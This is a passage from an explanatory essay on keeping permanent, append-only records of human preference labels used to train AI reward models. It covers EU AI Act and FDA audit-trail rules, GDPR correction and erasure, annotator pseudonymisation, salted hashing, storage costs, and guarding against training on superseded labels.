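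These duties are not yet in force. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but did not change the data governance duties. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, when the Act takes full effect according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A company that will sell a hiring system in 2028 may be collecting its preference labels now, so it has to start keeping records before the deadline.

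Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, which include those behind most chatbots. Article 53 and Annex XI require their developers to document the training process, the type and provenance of the data, and how they curated it. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) confirms that the amendments did not change the enforcement date. A developer could satisfy these rules with a general description that doesn't let anyone trace a particular score.

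The clearest legal requirement to append changes rather than overwrite records is an American rule from 1997. Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 11, governs electronic records that companies must keep for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Section 11.10(e) requires automatic, time-stamped audit trails of every entry, change and deletion, and says that "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information". The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself. A related rule for laboratory studies, section 58.130(e), also requires the reason for each change and the name of the person responsible.

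These rules cover drug trials and similar work, so they don't apply to an ordinary chatbot. The FDA announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail requirement. Still, companies in regulated industries have worked with such records for decades, so the idea is practical.

### Correction and erasure under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them. A label is probably personal data if the company can link it to an annotator. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are information about the examiner as well as the candidate.

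Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Under *Nowak*, the candidate's wrong answers were not inaccuracies that he could later correct, because the script's purpose was to show what he knew on the day. By analogy, an annotator who changes their mind has not made the old label inaccurate, since it correctly records what they chose at the time. Annotator 31's first label is inaccurate, because the software recorded a choice that the annotator never made. The company would have to correct it, but could argue that record 1, clearly marked as a fault, now accurately shows what the dataset once contained. Article 16 also lets people complete their data with a supplementary statement, which is a form of appending.

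Article 17, the right to erasure, is harder to reconcile with a permanent record. It applies, for example, if someone withdraws the consent the company relied on, or if the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The company normally has a month to respond. Exceptions cover legal obligations, legal claims and some research. The AI Act's ten-year rule is unlikely to justify keeping each annotator's labels, because a company can document a dataset without identifying the annotators.

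Separating identities from labels removes much of the conflict. In the label store, each annotator appears only as a code, such as 31, and a separate file links codes to people. If annotator 31 asks for erasure, the company deletes the link and keeps the labels. Marzahl and colleagues similarly anonymise people who leave a project but keep their annotations.

Deleting the link may not be enough, because the GDPR still treats data as personal if someone could reasonably identify the person by other means. If only one annotator worked on Sunday nights in Estonian, the timestamps and language would identify them. A written reason that mentions the annotator's own illness might also identify them. The company may have to round the dates, for instance to the month, and remove the written reasons. Rounding the date judged does little harm to the queries. The date entered can usually stay exact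 if the company imports labels in large batches, because it describes the batch.

The prompts need separate attention because a user's message may contain names or medical details. Replacing the annotator's name with a code doesn't protect the user.

When a company has to delete a record entirely, it can leave a deletion marker in its place. For record 1, the marker would show that the record existed, when it was added and removed, and that the company erased it on request. It should not include the choice or the annotator's code. An auditor can then see that the 2024 training data has a gap. If the markers show that 200 of 100,000 labels are missing, retraining on the rest should produce a similar model. But if all 200 were about hotlines, the model might behave differently on that topic, so the marker should include a broad topic where that doesn't identify anyone.

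The company also has to erase the label from old snapshots and backups. Removing a label from the current version of a Git project leaves it in the project's history, and editing a snapshot changes its hash, so the auditor can no longer verify the snapshot. The company can solve the second problem by hashing every record separately, then hashing the list of those hashes. Erasing a record doesn't change the list, so the auditor can still check every remaining record.

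But the hash of a deleted label could reveal the label. A preference label has few possible values, so someone who knew the record's other fields could hash the record with A, then with B, and see which hash matched. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to each record before hashing it and deletes the number along with the record, so that nobody can test these guesses afterward.

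Deleting a label doesn't change a reward model that has already learned from it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should judge case by case how likely anyone is to extract the data. It also noted that regulators can order a company to delete a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

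One choice among a million leaves little in a trained model that anyone could extract. The risk is greater if the company trained a language model on annotators' written explanations, because language models can memorise text. The only sure way to remove a label's influence is to retrain without it. To do that, the company needs to know which models used the label, so it should search its training lists before it deletes the record.

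### What a permanent record costs

Text is cheap to store. Suppose a company has a million pairs, each with 6 kilobytes of text and a 300-byte label record. The text takes 6 gigabytes, stored once, and the labels take 0.3 gigabytes. If the company relabels 15% of the pairs every year for five years, it adds 750,000 records, or about 0.2 gigabytes. Saving a full copy of the text and labels every week would take about 1.6 terabytes over the same period, which is still affordable but wasteful. Images, video and complete reinforcement learning logs take far more space, so a team may have to keep only a sample of them.

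Keeping a detailed record raises a bigger problem for privacy than for storage. A record of who judged what, when, where and how fast also shows how each person works, and a manager could use it to discipline slow annotators. The top grade in Greene's rubric requires location so that analysts can spot cultural differences or a bad translation of the instructions, but recording only the country or language would often be enough. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs, so a team should be able to say which question each field is needed to answer.

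Someone could still train on superseded labels by mistake. An engineer who loads all three records for pair 4127 gets two votes for B and one for A, although one of the votes for B came from a software fault. The pair also counts three times in the training loss, while a pair that nobody questioned counts once. Across a dataset, this would give the most disputed pairs the most influence.

The company can reduce this risk by making current labels the default. Ordinary training code then reads a table that contains only records with no end date, and engineers have to explicitly request older ones. Before each run, a program can also count the current records for each pair and stop the run if any pair has more than the training rule allows.
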